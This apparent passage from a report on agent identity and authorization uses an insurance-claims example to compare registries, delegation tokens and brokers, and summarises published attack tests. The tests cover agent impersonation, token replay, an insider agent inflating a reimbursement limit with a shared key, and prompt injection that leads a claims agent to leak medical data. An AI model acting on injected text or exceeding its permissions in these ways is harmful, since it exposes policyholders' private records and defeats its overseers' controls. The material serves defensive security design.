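An impostor who registers as the repair firm gets a key and can pass every test that it holds that key. To keep the impostor out, someone has to verify who controls the key before any system accepts it. If the insurer has only a few partners, it can call each firm on a number it already has and keep a list of approved firms and their keys. The signature on a firm's Agent Card then becomes useful, because the insurer can check it against a key on the list.

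A registry can do this for many agents at once. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built one for agents on people's own devices, but a company could follow the same steps. An outside service verifies the owner's identity. The owner signs the agent's details, including its address and public keys, and the registry checks them and adds its own signature.

The owner also writes a contact policy, which lists which agents may call and how often. When one agent wants to call another, the registry checks the policy and issues a one-time key only if the policy allows the call. The two agents use this key to set up a token that works only for that caller. At the insurer, the records agent's policy would list the claims agent but not the repair firm's agent.

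The drawback is that everyone has to trust the registry. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, examined what an attacker inside SAGA's registry could do. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru had helped design SAGA. The attacker could admit owners without verifying them, let agents make calls that the policy forbids, or ignore an owner's order to shut an agent down. The researchers measured how much three remedies would slow the registry:

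| Remedy | Requests handled, compared with SAGA |
|---|---|
| Several copies of the registry must agree on each answer | About 1% |
| Software monitors the registry's logs | About 95% |
| Auditing agents send test requests and check the answers | About 85% |

Only agreement between copies prevents a false answer, while monitoring and auditing detect one afterwards. Because agreement is slow, the researchers also built a mixed version that reserves it for the most sensitive agents. The insurer could require agreement for agents that reach medical files and rely on monitoring for an agent that books meeting rooms.

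Companies can also use verifiable credentials to vouch for one another without a shared registry. These are signed statements about the holder that anyone can check with the issuer's public key. In Glover's insurance example, a repair firm's agent proves the firm has a licence, insurance and a good record. A medical provider's agent reveals only the details the claim requires.

Glover reports that insurers have begun to issue proof-of-insurance credentials that logistics partners can check instantly. EU insurers must also accept the EU's digital identity wallet for customer logins by December 2027. But an insurer still has to decide whose statements about repair firms to believe. A genuine licence also does not show that a particular agent works for the firm, unless the credential names that agent's key.

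### Tokens that name the agents and the claim

Even a verified repair firm has no reason to read medical files, so the records agent also needs proof of what each caller is allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed a signed credential that identifies the user and the agent and lists what the agent may do and within what limits.

Companies can already produce something similar with token exchange, which can name the user and every agent in the chain. In the arrangement described in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the most common configuration mistake is to check that the token the agent submits was issued for the gateway, which will receive the new token. The check must instead look for the agent as the intended recipient, because the authorization server issued the submitted token for the agent.

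Names alone do not limit what an agent may do. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents a token whose holder can narrow the permission it passes on but never widen it. For example, a person's system allows a lead agent to search and send email for 30 minutes on a five-dollar budget. The lead agent gives the search to a specialist and adds a signed entry that permits only searching, on a one-dollar budget. The search server checks the whole chain of entries and refuses the request if any entry permits more than the one before it.

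If the insurer combined these ideas, its tokens for the neck injury might read like this in plain words:

| Holder | Contents of the token |
|---|---|
| Intake agent | The handler of claim 4812 authorises the intake agent to have the claim assessed, including the policyholder's earlier neck treatment. Valid for one hour and two handovers. |
| Claims agent | For the same handler, the intake agent has passed claim 4812 to the claims agent, which may request payments for the policyholder's earlier neck treatment to assess this claim. Valid for 15 minutes and one handover. |
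| Records agent | For the same handler, and at the request of the claims agent, the records agent may read those payments once, for claim 4812. Valid for two minutes, with no further handover. |

If the claims agent requested a neighbour's history, the records agent would find that the file does not match the token. The purpose is harder to enforce, because software cannot confirm that the claims agent is requesting the file "to assess this claim". The insurer has to turn the purpose into conditions that software can test, for example that the claim is still open and involves an injury.

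Under narrowing, no later token may permit more than the one before it, so the intake agent's token has to include access to medical files that the intake agent never reads. A thief who took over the intake agent could try to use that permission directly. The records agent should therefore also check who is calling and release treatment histories only to the claims agent.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend a similar limit inside a system of many small programs. The system exchanges an access token for a transaction token, which is valid for a single transaction with fixed details, instead of passing the access token from one program to the next. Someone who stole a transaction token from the insurer's payment system could not use it to change a payout of €1,200 to €12,000.

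Under the draft guide, when a request is sensitive enough to need a person's approval, the authorization server should obtain that approval itself, for instance by sending a prompt to the handler's registered phone. A click in the agent's own window does not count as authorization. In the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow, the agent asked the impostor to approve each change, but a prompt on the real administrator's phone would have reached the right person.

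These arrangements work best when one authorization server issues every token. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every system in a longer chain of agents trace the permission back to the person who gave it.

### Results of the attack tests

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested a situation much like the insurer's. In their simulated reimbursement system, a request passes over A2A from a client through a patient agent and a hospital agent to an insurance agent. The table compares their results with those for SAGA, AIP, and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, a program that checks every action an agent tries to take. Each team wrote the attacks used to test its own system.

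| System | Attacks | Result | Delay added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 8 kinds | 7 refused, 1 allowed within limits | 165 milliseconds per task |
| AIP | 6 kinds, 100 attempts each | All refused | 2.35 milliseconds per task |
| Donno and colleagues' system | 15 kinds | 14 refused | 5.11 milliseconds per request (median, without network time) |
| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | 4 scenarios, 11 attacks on its design, 200,000 forged or altered tokens | All refused | 0.0026 milliseconds per decision |

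SAGA's tests included the clearest cases of agent impersonation. A malicious agent presented another agent's signature from the registry, and the receiving agent refused it because the signature did not match the impostor's details. The receiving agent also refused a valid token that the malicious agent had copied from someone else. It accepted a malicious agent with its own valid token until the token expired or reached its request limit. Syros and colleagues assumed that nobody could register an agent under another person's name, so they did not test whether the registry would catch a false owner.

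AIP refused all 600 attack attempts, but these were repeats of only six attacks. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same attack every time, so the repeats add no evidence. Donno and colleagues make this point about their own repeated tests.

Ordinary signed tokens also stopped four of the six attacks tested against AIP, including forgery. They failed only when an agent passed on its permission too many times or gave no reason for passing it on, because ordinary tokens contain no rules against either. Prakash acknowledges that AIP's token does not by itself stop a thief from using a copy before it expires. AIP's main benefit to the insurer would be narrower permissions, and the insurer would still need proof of possession.

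In tests of Donno and colleagues' system, the one successful attack added permission to approve reimbursements during a handover. The software checked that the right agents had handled the request in the right order, but not whether their permissions had grown. The researchers tested this check on its own, and an outsider would have needed a secret key to use the flaw against the whole system.

A separate experiment tested what an insider could do with that key. Every component that created or checked permissions, including the hospital agent, had a copy. The researchers had the hospital agent raise the maximum reimbursement from €120 to €9,000, seal the altered permission with the shared key and sign the request with its own key. The request passed every check, so the insurance agent accepted it.

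The hospital agent could not have done this if the patient agent had signed the original permission with a private key that no other agent held. AIP uses private keys this way. The insurer and its repair firms should therefore never share a key for sealing permissions, even if the insurer trusts them. ServiceNow made a similar mistake when it gave every customer the same secret.

The delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to answer. SAGA added the most because its agents had to contact a registry. In the test, the two agents were in Asia and Europe and the registry was in the western United States, but the delay was still at most 0.6 percent of the time a task took. AIP added less than 0.1 percent. Speed is therefore a poor reason for the insurer to skip these checks.

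The tests are weaker evidence of how the systems would perform in a company. Prakash ran everything on a single machine, and Donno and colleagues left out the network. Their system also kept its list of used numbers in memory, so it lost the list whenever it restarted. If the insurer ran three copies of the records agent with separate lists, a thief who intercepted a request might be able to replay it to a copy that had not seen it.

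### A genuine agent that has been misled

The main objection to stronger authentication is that it cannot stop a confused deputy, an agent tricked into misusing its own access. For example, text in a claimant's document might lead a claims agent to request the neighbours' histories. The agent signs the request with its own key, so even a proof-of-possession check correctly accepts it.

Dantuluri and Sundi accept this objection and build their design around it. They assume that an attacker already controls the language model, and judge a system by how little the agent can then do. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked agent under their broker could take only the actions its task required, 1.5 on average. When agents passed on one unlimited bearer token, the hijacked agent could take all 8,100 actions in the simulation. That total means little because it depends on how many actions the researchers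 included, but the broker's limits did hold. A token for claim 4812 would protect neighbouring claims in the same way.

An agent with narrow permissions can still misuse the ones it has. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a test of permission rules that take account of what the agent has already done. For example, the rules can stop an agent from sending messages after it has read private data. The researchers used InjecAgent, a public collection of 1,054 attacks on agents. They assumed that each attack had already fooled the agent, and measured whether the rules would block its next action.

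The rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But 60.4 percent of the 510 attempts to cause direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. To stop these attempts, the software would have to check the details of the action, such as who will receive a message.

The insurer would face the same problem with the other driver in the collision. That driver's medical details belong to the claim, so the claims agent may read them. A claimant's document could lead the agent to include them in a letter to the claimant. The insurer could block this with a rule that such letters may contain only the recipient's own medical details, but it would have to anticipate the problem. No permission rule would help if the document instead led the agent to accept a false injury as real.

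### Work at NIST, the IETF and the OpenID Foundation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still planning its work on agent identity. Booth and colleagues proposed a project in February 2026 that would demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*. Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the proposal with three others, reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew more than 600 formal responses. That document announces a conference talk on NIST's next steps, scheduled for 10 November.

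The IETF is further along. Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, wrote their guide as individuals. By September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the guide and replaced their draft with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, not that it has approved it as a standard.

The guide combines existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol for agents. At a June meeting, its editors criticised the "illusion that everything is new", according to the minutes (IETF's *WIMSE Interim*, 2026). They wanted to identify what was missing and write new standards only for that. One such gap identified in the July draft is how to obtain a person's approval partway through a task. The draft also leaves each company to translate a task such as "assess this claim" into permissions, which may be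 the hardest part for the insurer.

Some people doubt that OAuth is a good basis for this work. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), its designers never meant it to handle delegation between agents efficiently. In *Secure Intent Protocol*, Goswami (2025) proposed Agentic JWT, which adds details about the agent and its workflow to an ordinary signed token. Goswami submitted it to the IETF as an individual draft, without a working group's backing. Prakash objects that an agent cannot narrow such a token itself and has to obtain a new one for each handover. This takes longer, but it lets the insurer's authorization server refuse the request.

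The OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for logging in, supplies several parts of the IETF guide. One is the method for sending an approval prompt to a person's phone. Another is the Shared Signals Framework, which lets one system warn others that it has cancelled a session or suspects that someone has stolen a token. If the insurer's authorization server sent such a warning, the records agent could refuse the stolen token at once instead of accepting it until it expired.

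### Costs for the insurer and its partners

SPIFFE automates much of the work of managing a separate key for every agent, but Prakash, whose own system competes with it, points out that it needs dedicated servers. Uber, Stripe and Netflix run it, so a large insurer probably could too, but a repair firm with a dozen employees would need a supplier to run it for them.

Short-lived tokens also make the insurer more dependent on its authorization server. If tokens last five minutes and the server is down for an hour, the claims agent soon stops working. The insurer would need either a backup server or tokens that last somewhat longer, which would give a thief more time to use a stolen one.

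Older systems may not support the new credentials. A claims database from the 1990s, for example, might accept only a username and password. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to exchange its credential for one that the old system accepts, but a thief could still steal the older credential. It would be safer to keep the password in a gateway that checks the caller's token before connecting, and to block every other route to the database.

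Partners pose a different problem because a hospital has its own authorization server and rules. Under the draft guide, the records agent would obtain a signed grant from the insurer's server and exchange it at the hospital's server for a token that works there. The hospital must first agree to trust the insurer's grants. Both organizations must also define permissions the same way. "Neck treatment" might cover only physiotherapy at the insurer but every visit to the orthopaedic department at the hospital. Glover lists the lack of common standards for messages and their meaning as one of the main barriers, along with old systems and scattered data.

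A detailed token can also reveal too much. If it names the handler, the policyholder and every agent in the chain, the hospital learns how the insurer organises its work and who handles which claim. Kasselman and colleagues advise companies to share only the identity details that a partner needs for its decision. The insurer could replace the handler's name with a reference number and give the hospital the name only if something went wrong.
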